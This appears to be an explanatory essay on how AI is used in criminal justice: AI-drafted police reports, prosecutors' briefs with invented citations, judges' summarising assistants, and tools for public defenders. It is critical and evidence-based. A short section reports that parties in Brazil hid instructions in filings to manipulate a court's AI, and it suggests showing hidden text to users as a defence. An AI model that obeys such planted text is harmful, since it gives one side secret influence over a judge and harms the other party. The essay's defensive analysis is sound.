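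An experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues in the same year partly supports this worry. They showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then questioned some of them through a chatbot that introduced false details and agreed with wrong answers. Those people formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not misled. Because the researchers built the chatbot to mislead, the result shows that machine-written text can alter a witness's memory, but it doesn't show how often police reports drafted with AI do so.

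Investigators can't always check afterwards what the software wrote. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it this way to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the original draft, a defence lawyer cannot see which sentences came from the model, or whether the officer deleted something that helped the defendant.

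### Whether it saves time, and how accurate it is

According to the University of Oxford, Axon says that US officers spend up to 40% of their time on reports and that its Draft One software halves this. If both figures were right, the software would save officers up to a fifth of their working time.

The best test so far is a randomised trial that Ian Adams and colleagues ran with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and published in 2024. It covered 85 officers and 755 reports, and officers took about as long to write reports with the AI as without it. A comparison using a full year of the department's reports gave the same result. Officers elsewhere say the software saves them hours a week, but their estimates are weak evidence because editing can feel quicker than typing even when it takes as long. The software has probably improved since the trial.

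Checking a draft properly also takes time. Arizona's state police require troopers to compare each draft with the camera footage and other evidence, and to verify times, names, places and actions. For a 45-minute stop, a trooper has to watch much of the footage, so an officer who saves a lot of time is probably skipping some of the checking.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. Axon ran a blind comparison in which reviewers rated Draft One's narratives as good as or better than officers' own on qualities such as completeness, neutrality and coherence, but a false report can score well on all of these. A more useful test would check finished reports written with and without AI against the video and count the factual errors, but nobody seems to have published one. Officers make mistakes too, so counting errors only in the AI-assisted reports would not show whether AI makes reports worse.

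### The Arizona ruling

At about half past midnight on October 29, 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped a 37-year-old man on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported that the man had been driving 100 miles an hour, that his breath smelled of alcohol, that the car had several open containers in it and that he showed six of six signs of intoxication in field sobriety tests. The police accused him of drunk driving, speeding and having an open container.

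These facts would normally be more than enough for probable cause. But the trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo AI had helped generate the report and that "all facts and statements are based solely on the officer's account." The full disclosure appears in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026).

Daniel Fenzel, the Maricopa County Superior Court commissioner conducting the first hearing, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether a generative AI had written all or part of the factual allegations. He therefore could not determine probable cause "at this time", and he released the man. The case continued, but the man did not appear for his arraignment on November 12.

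Some of the coverage is wrong about the outcome. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) describes a dismissal but also lists the charges as still pending. Henderson calls the missed date a trial date, but a trial two weeks after an arrest would be very early.

The best argument for the ruling is that a statement of probable cause is useful only if it reports what somebody perceived. A camera's microphone can't record the smell of alcohol, so that detail had to come from the trooper or from the model. Drunk-driving reports mention the smell so routinely that a language model would be likely to add it if the trooper had left it out. Fenzel could not question the trooper, and the disclosure gave a general assurance without explaining what the software had done. The remedy was also fairly mild, since the prosecution could submit a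 better statement.

Sean Harrington, who directs the AI and Legal Technology Lab at Arizona State University's law school, told the Phoenix Focal that the ruling "didn't really seem to hold water". He pointed out that no rule forbids officers from drafting probable cause statements with AI, and that they remain responsible for every fact in the statements. Fenzel identified no error. Judges accept hearsay at this stage, and police have long copied stock phrases from templates, so it is not obvious why a draft that the trooper had adopted should carry no weight.

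The ruling also penalizes disclosure. If the trooper had left it out, Fenzel would have had no reason to doubt the statement, and the man would probably have stayed in custody or been released on conditions. If other judges follow Fenzel, officers who can choose whether to disclose will have a good reason not to.

The missed court date is a bad result of the ruling but a weak argument against it, because a judge who can't find probable cause has no basis for holding someone, however likely the person is to disappear. Harrington's position seems stronger, since an officer who signs a statement has taken responsibility for it, and other evidence could confirm the facts behind the charge. But Fenzel's question was fair, and a phone call to the trooper might have answered it.

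In a second case, Fenzel was less strict. Police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested a woman on November 12 after a family dispute, and the officer disclosed that Draft One had generated the report. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony, aggravated assault, because the narrative described no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the two misdemeanours, but wrote that the evidence carried limited weight because he knew so little about what the AI had contributed. Both decisions came from one commissioner and don't bind other judges.

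### What officers have to disclose

Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reports that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use. In the email, dated November 10, the office admitted that prosecutors did not know exactly what judges wanted to see, according to the Phoenix Focal. The email included a template in which the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation, that every fact came from the officer's own investigation, and that the AI did not determine probable cause.

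An officer who used Draft One could not truthfully sign this, because Draft One writes the narrative from the recording before the officer writes anything. The template may not satisfy Fenzel either, because the trooper's disclosure had already attributed every fact to the officer, and Fenzel still wanted to know how much the AI had contributed.

Utah and California passed early laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah's Senate Bill 180 took effect that May, and California's Senate Bill 524 took effect in January 2026.

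| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the report | States that it contains AI-generated content | States that AI wrote it fully or in part, and names each program |
| Officer's confirmation | Has read the report and checked it for accuracy | Has reviewed the report, and its facts are true and correct |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | Police keep it as long as the final report |
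| Record of use | No duty to keep one | Police record who used the AI and which footage it drew on |

Utah's rule produces roughly the kind of disclosure that Fenzel found inadequate. California's rule preserves the first draft, which could answer his question because a lawyer can compare it with the final report and the footage. The draft probably won't help much at the first hearing, when nobody has had time to ask for it. It should be more useful at a suppression hearing, where the defence can question the officer about each change. California also removes the officer's choice about disclosure, which matters if judges are going to treat disclosed AI use with suspicion. The duty to disclose will work only if it is enforced, since a reader can't reliably tell from the prose whether AI wrote a report.

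### Invented cases in a brief against release

California's law covers police reports, not the briefs that prosecutors file in court. In the summer of 2025, Kyle Kjoller was in jail in Nevada County, California, awaiting trial on firearms charges. His lawyers asked the state Court of Appeal for a writ of habeas corpus, an order used to test whether a detention is lawful. On September 4, the district attorney's office filed an answer defending the detention.

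The prosecution's answer cited eight cases. Three did not exist and three more were real but did not support the prosecution's point, according to *California Courts Send Clear Message*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block. When Kjoller's lawyers looked up the references for the invented cases, they found real decisions about an arbitration clause, uninsured motorists and whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026, *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*). The prosecutor, Madison Maxwell, had verified the answer under penalty of perjury.

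Her office had already been warned on August 28, when a trial judge pointed out invented quotations in another prosecutor's brief. The office says it immediately told its lawyers not to rely on AI. Kjoller's lawyers and the public defender later found similar errors in two more cases, in which prosecutors were opposing mental health diversion, which lets a defendant receive treatment instead of standing trial. The table uses the dates in Santina and colleagues' filing.

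| What the brief opposed | Filed in 2025 | Who found the errors | Days until the office withdrew or fully corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding evidence | August 8 | Trial judge | 20 |
| Diversion, first defendant | August 13 | Defence | 145 |
| Kjoller's release | September 4 | Defence | 176 |
| Diversion, second defendant | September 11 | Defence | 126 |

The office amended both diversion briefs in November but left some of the errors in, so Santina and colleagues count six faulty briefs. Santina and colleagues are advocates for one side, but District Attorney Jesse Wilson conceded their main point in February 2026, when he acknowledged that the Kjoller brief had "all the markings" of AI errors, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*.

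Before that, the office had denied it for months. Maxwell told Kjoller's lawyers that she had mixed up cases open in different browser tabs. Her superior, Lydia Stuart, suggested to the public defender that it was unethical to raise the use of AI without a good-faith basis. Stuart later described this as a reminder of the general rules on such motions.

The Court of Appeal agreed that Kjoller's detention was unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing, so the prosecutors who had cited invented cases lost the argument. The court twice refused to sanction them, though his lawyers had asked for $23,000 for the time they spent uncovering the errors, the ABA Journal reports. Kjoller was later convicted of firearms offences, but that does not affect whether his earlier detention was lawful.

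In January 2026 the California Supreme Court ordered the Court of Appeal to make the prosecutor's office explain why it should not face sanctions. It was the first case of its kind to reach the Supreme Court, according to the Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026). CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported that the Court of Appeal appointed a judge in August to take evidence. *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, by Civil Rights Corps, the nonprofit that represents Kjoller, describes only an announced plan to appoint one. The question of sanctions was still open in August.

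Shortly before that decision, Maxwell, who had resigned in May, said in a sworn declaration that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training and had refused to let her report the errors immediately. She said she had used AI to edit documents and had not known it could insert cases that do not exist. She could not say for certain which errors came from the AI, her own drafting or the effects of an illness. If the editing did cause some of them, even the "writing aid" in Maricopa County's template may put false statements into a document.

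CalMatters describes these as among the only known cases in the country of prosecutors filing AI-made falsehoods. By comparison, the researcher Damien Charlotin has logged more than 130 Californian filings of all kinds containing such falsehoods, but prosecutors' errors may be less likely to be discovered. Nevada County's prosecutors did not report any of the six faulty briefs themselves, and Kjoller had help from a national nonprofit. At an ordinary first hearing, a defence lawyer with a few minutes per client has little chance to check a prosecutor's citations. The prosecutors' office says an audit of 18 months of briefs found only minor citation problems in its other briefs, but as of March 2026 it had not told Kjoller's lawyers how it did the audit.

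The office has since trained its staff and switched to an AI tool from a legal research company, which should make invented cases rarer. Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, limit their use of AI more strictly. According to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, they use it for legal research and to search body-camera footage, but not to write motions. District Attorney Sim Gill gave the example of a 45-minute call with five officers, which produces nearly four hours of video. The software flags the moments that seem to matter, and a lawyer watches those. This approach keeps invented text out of the court file, but if the software misses a moment that would have helped the defendant, the prosecutor may never see it.

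## AI assistants that summarise files and draft rulings for judges

Some judges now have a language model to help them read case files. It could save them the most work at the intermediate hearing, where the judge may need to know thousands of pages. *Los jueces y la IA*, a column in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder, gives the example of organised-crime cases with dozens of defendants, hours of intercepted calls and contradictory expert reports. It suggests that AI could index such files, build timelines, compare statements and warn the court when a pre-trial detention deadline is close.

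### From the file to the signature

Most assistants work in roughly the same way. A clerk uploads the file, and software turns the scans into text and splits it into short passages. When the judge asks a question, such as what evidence links the accused to the offence, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with page references. The judge can then ask for a draft ruling, edit it and sign it.

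The model can only use the passages it receives, so a poor search produces a poor summary. Newer models can take in many hundreds of pages at once, which can make the search unnecessary, but they still have to select what goes into a two-page summary.

Los Angeles County courts are testing Learned Hand, a tool that takes in hundreds of pages of filings along with samples of the judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). It produces summaries and drafts of tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that Californian judges often issue before they hear argument. Imitating the judge's style saves editing, but makes it harder to tell afterwards which sentences the judge wrote.

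### One missing statement

Suppose the police accuse a man of robbing a pharmacy at 9:40 pm, and the file has 1,400 pages. The cashier picked him out from photographs, and his phone connected to a mast near the pharmacy at 8:50. But a bus driver recognised a man in a photograph and told an officer that the man had been on his bus at 9:35, on the other side of the city. The driver did not know the passenger's name, and the officer did not write down why she was asking. The page that identifies the man in the photograph is in another volume.

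The judge asks for a summary of the evidence for and against the accused. The driver's statement contains neither the man's name nor the word "pharmacy", so the search leaves it out of the passages sent to the model. The summary describes the cashier's identification and the phone record correctly and gives the right page numbers, but it also states that the file contains no evidence in the accused's favour.

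| Question for the judge | With the summary alone | With the driver's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough for a trial? | Yes, because the identification and the phone record fit together | Perhaps, but the judge has to deal with an alibi first |
| Can the driver testify? | No, because a bus across the city looks irrelevant | Yes |
| Should the accused stay in custody? | The evidence looks strong, which favours custody | The evidence is weaker, which favours release |
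| Did the police run the photo identification lawfully? | Same answer | Same answer |

The ruling on the driver could do the most lasting damage, because trial judges in Mexico, with few exceptions, hear only the evidence listed in the order opening the trial.

A defence lawyer who has found the statement will object at the hearing, and the judge will probably correct the mistake. But the lawyer has the same 1,400 pages and many other clients, and may have missed the statement too. The prosecutor may know about the driver but is unlikely to see the judge's working notes. An appeal court would see a ruling in which almost every sentence is true. In practice, a judge who reads the file is best placed to notice the mistake, but the assistant is meant to save the judge from reading all of it.

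An omission is harder to catch than a fabricated citation because there is nothing to look up. A judge could check every page reference in a summary that leaves out a witness statement and find no error. It would help more if the software listed every witness statement in the file, with one line on each, and marked those the summary had not used. A judge can read a list of 25 statements in a few minutes, and the parties could correct the list before the hearing.

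Even a good tool can miss important statements in a large file. If 20 statements matter and the tool has a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 99%, the chance is still 18%. These figures assume that misses are independent, but real misses probably cluster among statements whose importance depends on another document.

Summaries can also leave out expressions of doubt. In a 2025 study of 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found that the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make overly broad claims. That figure doesn't apply to witness statements, but the same tendency could lead a summary to report that a witness identified the accused when the witness said only that it might have been him.

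### What courts are testing

Judges used chatbots before their courts had any plan for it. Socol de la Osa and Remolina (2024) found in *Artificial intelligence at the bench* that judges in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India had taken up generative AI case by case, without dealing adequately with the risks. In an early example from March 2023, Anoop Chitkara, a High Court judge in Punjab and Haryana, India, refused bail to a man accused of a fatal assault. His order included ChatGPT's answer to a question about bail when the attackers had acted with cruelty. He added that the answer was not an opinion on the merits of the case.

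Courts are starting official pilots. The table compares four courts or court systems, and the Córdoba column describes a pre-trial court in Argentina at the end of 2023.

| | Los Angeles | Riverside, California | Crown Court, England and Wales | Córdoba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys | Judges, lawyers and court staff, once the tools exist | Six of nine staff surveyed |
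| Tasks | Research, summaries, draft tentative rulings | Research memos | Research, case analysis, summaries | Sorting arguments, improving and checking rulings |
| Criminal cases | Not yet, but the contract allows some | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Telling the parties | Only if AI wrote the whole document | Only if AI wrote the whole document | No rule announced | No step for it |
| Published results | None | None | None | Time per ruling and a staff survey |

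The Californian details come from CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Riverside contract is worth $10,000. The Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000 and also lets the court use the tool for motions to suppress evidence, which can decide a criminal case before trial. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called this kind of use his greatest concern.

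It is unclear how the Los Angeles court is using the tool. Its executive officer said judges were using it to help draft tentative rulings, but a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing it only on motions judges had already decided, and was months or even years away from adopting such a tool. The contract allows tests on live cases. Neither court would say whether the parties knew about the testing.

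The disclosure rule will probably almost never apply, because it covers only documents that AI wrote entirely. A judge who changes one paragraph of a ten-page draft has nothing to disclose. California's law on police reports is stricter, since officers must disclose AI use even if the software wrote only part of the report.

The company behind Learned Hand says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but as of May 2026 it had not published any results. The Los Angeles court plans to evaluate the tool every three months against the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but did not explain how it would measure them. Testing the tool on motions that judges have already decided would let evaluators easily count how often a draft left out an argument or a piece of evidence that the real ruling had relied on.

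The English plan is at a much earlier stage. In the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, ministers announced in June 2026 that they would develop AI legal assistants for the Crown Court and test them in controlled settings first. A separate tool would help judges find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. The Ministry of Justice says that AI will play no role in judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. This is hard to reconcile with a tool that analyses case material, because a summary can influence a decision by what it leaves out. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reports that the head of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for a thorough evaluation. The assistants did not exist when they were announced, so the ministry can record error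 rates from the start.

Guatemala's judicial branch has begun piloting AI under rules that limit its use and require human supervision. Guatemalan lawyers have warned about errors and bias, according to Prensa Libre's *La IA llega a la justicia de Guatemala* (2026). Prensa Libre's *Plan piloto para implementar la IA en el OJ suma Q1.3 millones* (2026) puts the cost at 1.3 million quetzales (about $170,000), spread over 15 purchases from the only bidder, so the courts had no rival product to compare. It is unclear whether the pilot covers the intermediate hearing, whether judges must tell the parties, or what the courts are measuring.

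Guatemala's Supreme Court has also hired an AI platform to help draft its rulings on cassation, the last appeal in a case. *La casación, "el último recurso", partirá de la inteligencia artificial* (España, 2026) reports that the court avoided giving details. These rulings come long after the intermediate hearing, but lower courts may well copy the Supreme Court.

### Slower rulings in Córdoba

The Córdoba column is based on an account by Giordano, the judge who introduced the models there. *Integración de Herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial para sintetizar agravios y fundamentos* describes the court for gender and family violence where she was the judge until November 2023. In October 2023 she encouraged her staff to use language models, and they mostly chose ChatGPT. They used it mainly on written challenges to prosecutors' decisions to send a case to trial or to hold someone in pre-trial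 detention, which prosecutors there can order in some cases.

A staff member uploads the defence's challenge and questions the model until the points in dispute are clear. They do the same with the prosecutor's decision and compare the two positions. The judge considers this analysis and decides. Staff then write the ruling, and the model improves the wording and checks that the text answers each point. Giordano stresses that none of this replaces reading the file.

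Reading matters especially here because the judge may rule only on the points that the challenge raises. If the model drops one of the defence's arguments, the ruling may not address it. This omission is easier to catch than the missing bus driver, though, because the defence wrote the challenge and will notice an unanswered argument.

After the court started using the models, its staff took longer to resolve challenges, averaging 23.56 days in October to December 2023 compared with 12 days in the three months before. The number of challenges was nearly the same (41 and 39). The criminal procedure code gives the judge three days. Two employees who used AI became faster, with their averages falling from 41 and 47 days to 16 and about 24.

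Giordano sees the two employees who became faster as a first sign that AI helps, but cautions that other factors could explain the change. This is weak evidence, because both had been more than three times slower than the court's average. A few difficult cases can slow an employee's average that much when they handle only a handful of challenges in a quarter, so their times would probably have fallen anyway.

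The slowdown is not good evidence against AI either. The court received more urgent daily requests in the later period (255 against 209), such as applications for search warrants, and staff have to interrupt their other work to answer them. The cases may also have been harder, and the judge left partway through. Giordano credits AI with helping the court answer the daily requests on the day they arrived, but her staff had told her they did not use it for that work.

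All six employees who used AI said that it saved them time, in a quarter when the court's average time nearly doubled. Police officers also estimated that AI-written reports saved them time, but the Manchester trial did not support their estimates. Trust in the tool was mixed. The nine people surveyed gave it an average of 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, and two rated it not at all reliable.

Staff suggested another use that seems more promising. When the court authorises a search, the AI could compare the police statement, the prosecutor's request and the court's order, and catch errors such as a house number typed as 262 instead of 226, which a person can confirm in seconds.

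Uploading files from family violence cases to a commercial chatbot also creates a privacy problem. In a pilot in another Argentine province, having to remove personal data limited what staff could do with the tools, particularly when they could not negotiate the privacy terms (Poder Judicial de Mendoza, *Resultados Programa Piloto IA generativa*, 2025). Removing names may also make summaries worse, because names help a model connect documents about the same person.

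### Invented law in signed rulings

By September 27, 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,086 decisions worldwide involving citations invented by AI, 1,430 of them in the United States, according to Cuarto Poder. Most involve filings by lawyers and people representing themselves, but judges have made the same mistake. Courts in Colombia and India have annulled rulings for relying on citations that did not exist.

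In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that had serious errors, including invented quotations. They told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts went out without the usual checks. The cases were civil, but judges in criminal cases depend on the same checks and often have less time for them.

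An invented case can also end up in a ruling when the judge has not used AI, because judges in many US courts sign orders drafted by the winning side. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order that relied on two fictitious cases, apparently because the trial judge had signed a draft by the husband's lawyer. Invented cases in a prosecutor's draft could similarly end up in an order that keeps someone in jail.

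In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the judge had forgotten to delete a chatbot's sentence telling him that a section was ready to copy and paste. The problem came to light only because of that sentence. The appeal court could not tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and it ordered a new trial before a different judge.

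Tools that search real cases still make mistakes. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions, and they published the results in 2025. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. The products have changed since, so the figures are probably out of date. About a dozen of the 51 Californian courts that answered requests from CalMatters said they used AI from these two companies or Microsoft.

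### When the draft comes before the decision

A Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts might take an AI draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Psychologists call this anchoring, and it affects legal professionals even when the starting point is meaningless. In a 2006 experiment, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll loaded dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand in an invented shoplifting case. Those who rolled a high number gave an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one.

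Unlike a dice roll, an AI draft contains information about the case, so a judge who moves towards it may make a better decision if the draft is good. Judges have also long worked from their clerks' drafts. But a clerk has usually read the file and can say which parts seemed doubtful, whereas one AI tool may make the same mistake in every courtroom that uses it.

Judges in Dane County and Utah mostly ignored risk scores, but a draft ruling is harder to ignore. A judge can reject a score without any effort, whereas a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new ruling, often with other cases waiting.

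Courts can reduce the problem by changing the order of work. In Córdoba, the judge decides before the model helps with the wording, although the model has already sorted the arguments by then. In Los Angeles, the tool can draft a tentative ruling before the judge has settled on an outcome. A court could require judges to record a provisional decision and their main reason for it before they open the draft. Counting how often they then changed their minds would be a simple way to measure the draft's influence.

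### Hidden instructions in filings

A language model receives the judge's question and the parties' documents together as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Cuarto Poder reports that people in Brazil have been fined for hiding instructions in filings to manipulate the court's AI.

If hidden text in a file lets one side influence the judge's assistant without the other side knowing, the effect is close to speaking privately with the judge. This is easier to prove than an omission, because the hidden text stays in the file. Court software should show users any text that a person reading the page would not see. Some risk would remain, so judges still need to compare surprising summaries with the documents themselves.

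### Experiments with language models

In some experiments the model decides a case alone. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the materials from an earlier study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war-crimes case. The study varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether a precedent supported him. The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy and hardly at all on the precedent, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o's.

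Sympathy was legally irrelevant in that case, so the model arguably followed the law better than the judges. That might help with a suppression motion, which depends largely on legal rules. A release decision depends more on a person's circumstances, and Llama 3 was harsher than the judge in the Dane County bail cases.

A defendant's dialect can also affect a model's verdict. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked several language models to convict or acquit an invented defendant based only on something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard American English. Pre-trial files contain a lot of transcribed speech, so courts should repeat this test on the models they plan to use. All three studies used models that developers have since replaced.

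In a randomised trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete six legal tasks with a legal research assistant, with OpenAI's o1-preview or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by between 34% and 140% on most tasks. Students using o1-preview produced more invented material than students without AI, while those using the research assistant, which drew on legal sources, produced about the same amount. These results are encouraging for research memos but are weaker evidence about summarising an investigation for a judge, because the students did not have to search thousands of pages for a statement that nobody had told them about.

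*Evaluating AI decision tools in Ecuador's courts* (Rodríguez-Salcedo, Martínez-Bonilla and colleagues) compared 25 real cases from before the courts adopted AI support with 25 from after. It matched the groups by court and type of procedure but did not assign cases at random. Cases with AI support finished 23.5 days sooner on average, and the rulings cited more law per thousand words. As in the Córdoba comparison, where the result went the other way, anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the difference. More citations are not necessarily an improvement unless somebody checks that they are real and relevant.

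Agreement between evaluators also rose, from 0.65 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If two evaluators would agree on half the cases by chance, these scores mean they agreed on about 83% and 90% of cases, a difference of about two cases with 25 in each group. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy, because two judges who read the same summary without the bus driver's statement would probably agree with each other.

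## AI in the hands of public defenders

The state pays public defenders to represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and many defenders have very little time for each client. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanours per lawyer in Utah and 1,000 clients in parts of Louisiana. A lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year can give each of 525 cases less than four hours, including time in court, and one police call can produce nearly that much video.

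At a first hearing, the defender may have only a few minutes with the client. Defenders most want help with footage, which usually comes later. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixteen of the 17 were eager to use AI on the evidence, although ten had never used it for work. The researchers wrote to more than 150 lawyers individually and few replied, so the sample may lean towards people interested in the subject.

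### Searching the footage

Programs such as JusticeText link each transcript to its recording, which may come from a body camera, an interview or a jail phone call. The lawyer can search for a word, or ask when the officer read the suspect his rights. Eight of the interviewees wanted software that finds moments like this. One described a case in which prosecutors handed over 12 hours of video, about ten of them irrelevant.

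A lawyer can check something the software finds in a minute by watching the clip, but checking that it missed nothing means watching all the recordings. A search for "lawyer" won't find a suspect who said "I want somebody to represent me", and a transcript won't show what happened in silence. Speech recognition has also made more mistakes with Black speakers, so it may miss more of what Black clients said. Several interviewees said they would still watch the recordings themselves as a case progressed, but with four hours per client, many probably won't have time.

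Some tools let lawyers search by argument instead of by word. About 65 defender offices used JusticeText by late 2024, according to Axios' *Putting AI to work for public defenders* (2024). A lawyer can enter a theory of the defence, and the program returns moments that support or undermine it. The moments that undermine it may be more valuable, since the prosecutor could find them too.

A lawyer can also give a language model the police report and the transcript, and ask it to match each sentence in the report to a moment in the recording. The lawyer can then ask the officer about any sentences without a match, although some true sentences, such as those about smells, will never have one. This check would be particularly useful for reports drafted with AI.

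Defence lawyers in Dane County, Wisconsin, found a related discrepancy in a sexual assault case. In July 2023 they asked the court to dismiss the charge after noticing inconsistencies in how the lead investigator described and documented his use of a body camera. AI helped them find some of the evidence, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). JusticeText's co-founder, Devshi Mehrotra, told Thomson Reuters about a Florida defender who used the program to isolate footage that the state had never introduced, and got a second-degree murder charge reduced to manslaughter at trial. These stories show that the tools can help the defence, but companies don't publicise cases in which their software missed something.

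### Drafting motions

The best evidence on legal research comes from New Jersey, where the state public defender's office tried two approaches with Princeton researchers. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, report that experienced defenders first put questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The office then built a search library from its own material, including nearly 2,900 appeal briefs.

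| | NotebookLM | Search library |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 100 | 194 |
| What the defender gets | A written answer with references | Up to five passages from the office's documents, each with a short AI summary |
| Result | 66% of answers had a problem | 66% of the passages that defenders rated were relevant |
| Typical failure | Invented or wrong references, missed legal distinctions, padding | A search for a rule that helps the defence returned the version prosecutors use |

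One 66% figure is an error rate and the other is a success rate, so the library was still wrong about a third of the time. Its mistakes matter less because an irrelevant passage wastes a minute of the lawyer's time, whereas an invented reference can end up in a motion. The library can also miss relevant passages. On a public version of the test, the best search model put only 37% of them in its top five results. Each question had about three relevant passages, so a defender would typically see one. Language models have improved quickly, and NotebookLM's error rate may well be lower now.

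A suppression motion depends largely on rules and precedents, which a library of old briefs can supply. A release motion depends more on the client. If a lawyer gives a language model only the charge and asks for a release motion, it will produce generic paragraphs about community ties that the judge has read before. It may also invent facts, such as a supportive sister. A useful motion would include specific details, for example that the client starts work at six, that a named relative will drive him to court, and that the clerk sent his last notice to the wrong address. The lawyer has to get those facts from the client, and AI helps only by freeing time for that conversation.

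Fabricated citations can come from clients as well as lawyers. In late 2023 a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, cited three cases that did not exist in a motion to end Cohen's supervised release early. Cohen had found them with Google's chatbot Bard, and his lawyer had not checked them. One of the people Cheong and colleagues interviewed said clients now arrive with advice from ChatGPT, and their lawyers have to talk them out of it.

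Some uses carry little risk. Defenders in the study use ChatGPT to rewrite explanations of court procedure in simpler language, in one case at a reading level suited to an eleven- or twelve-year-old. The lawyer can do this without entering anything about the client.

### Preparing for the intermediate hearing

To prepare for an intermediate hearing, the defender can give a language model the accusation, the prosecution's list of evidence and the witness statements. The model can return a table of what each item is supposed to prove, possible grounds for excluding it, and questions to raise. In *Hardwiring Justice*, a guide for defence lawyers, Westcott (2026) suggests using AI similarly to find weak points in eyewitness testimony or in the handling of physical evidence. The output will include standard objections that don't fit the case, so it is mainly useful as a checklist.

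The defender also has information that the judge's software lacks. In the pharmacy robbery described earlier, the software missed the bus driver's statement. If the accused tells his lawyer that he was on a bus, the lawyer can search the 1,400 pages for mentions of a bus and find the driver's statement in seconds.

But the client's account is also the most sensitive thing the lawyer knows. One defender told Cheong and colleagues that he wanted to give the software as much information as possible, but that "confidentiality is what limits me from doing that".

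### Checking a client's risk score

Software that reads court records could help a defender check the nine answers in a Public Safety Assessment against records from several places. Checking them is harder than redoing the assessment's arithmetic, which doesn't require a language model.

The 21-year-old in the earlier example had an old charge dismissed. If staff wrongly recorded it as a felony conviction, his failure-to-appear points would rise from 3 to 4, leaving that score at 4. His new-arrest points would rise from 6 to 7, raising that score from 4 to 5. Under Dane County's former rule, the recommendation would change from a signature bond to cash bail. The lawyer can correct the error at the hearing if somebody finds the dismissal in the court record in time.

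Westcott also suggests that AI can summarise the validation studies and known criticisms of a tool. In Pennington County, for example, a defender could tell the judge that the failure-to-appear score did no better than guessing for Native American defendants. The defender would need to read the study first, because a wrong figure would damage the argument.

### What offices have reported

There is very little public evidence on what AI does for defenders. Westcott cites a survey in which a majority believed that AI outperformed manual evidence review and saved them six to ten hours a week. A polling firm ran the survey for Rev, which sells transcription. Westcott calls the respondents defence attorneys, but the survey was open to any legal professional working in "criminal defense or criminal justice", which could include prosecutors. The time savings are the respondents' own estimates.

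The district attorney and public defender of Ventura County, California, discussed AI at a university forum in November 2026. Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) reports that AI has brought both offices advantages and disadvantages.

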